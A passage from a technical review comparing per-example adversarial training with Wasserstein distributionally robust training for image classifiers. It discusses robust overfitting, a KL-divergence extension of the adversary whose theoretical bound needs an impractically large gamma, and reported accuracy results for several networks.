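Bui and colleagues expected networks trained against an adversary that moves the whole distribution to generalise better to unseen data than networks trained against one that perturbs each image separately. In per-example training, accuracy under attack on the test set often starts to fall soon after the first cut in the learning rate, although the network keeps improving on the training set. Liu, Wang and colleagues observed the same decline in Wasserstein training in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), which is some evidence against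 a strong version of the claim.

They attribute the overfitting to sampling error and let the adversary change the data in a second way. After moving the data within a Wasserstein ball, the adversary may shift the resulting distribution by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of up to γ, for example by giving difficult images more weight. They report that this reduces the overfitting with almost no extra computation. They also prove that the worst-case training loss bounds the average loss under per-example attacks on new data, provided that the Wasserstein radius is somewhat larger than the attack size and γ is large enough.

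The required γ grows with the number of small balls needed to cover the space of possible images. Liu and colleagues argue that this number is manageable because CIFAR-10 images vary in only about 26 dimensions. But covering a 26-dimensional cube with boxes a tenth as wide takes 10²⁶ boxes, so for 50,000 images γ would have to be about 10²². The theorem is therefore no help in choosing γ at this scale, and the evidence for the method has to come from its experiments.

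Overfitting also complicates comparisons between methods. If one network has trained past its best epoch and another has not, their final scores reflect training length as well as the choice of adversary. Comparing each network at its best epoch, chosen on held-out validation images, avoids this.

### The best case for each approach

The case for per-example training is stronger when an attacker has a separate budget for each input, because it addresses that threat directly, requires the least computation of the robust methods compared here, and can be evaluated with AutoAttack, a standard test. Improving the network and its training data can also matter more than the choice of adversary. In the earlier comparison of attacks, the WideResNet-94-16, without order-2 fine-tuning, had 58.72% accuracy under the 2023 order-2 attack and 93.68% on clean images. The best of the five fine-tuned networks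 reached 58.02% and 88.88%. The networks differ in size, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that a strong per-example defence can also provide considerable distributional robustness.

The best evidence for Wasserstein training at order 2 is the Chen and Lee network. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning raised its order-2 accuracy by 9.66 points and its pointwise accuracy by 1.98, but lowered its clean accuracy by 1.10. A user who already has a per-example network and faces an attacker with a shared budget can try this without training from scratch. The case for the convex-network adversary is strongest when only a few quantities are uncertain. In the pole-balancing task, for example, its policy lasted more than twice as long as the per-example one on both poles. For images, its higher clean and robust accuracy may justify the longer training, if the advantage holds against a stronger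 per-example network given the same computing time.
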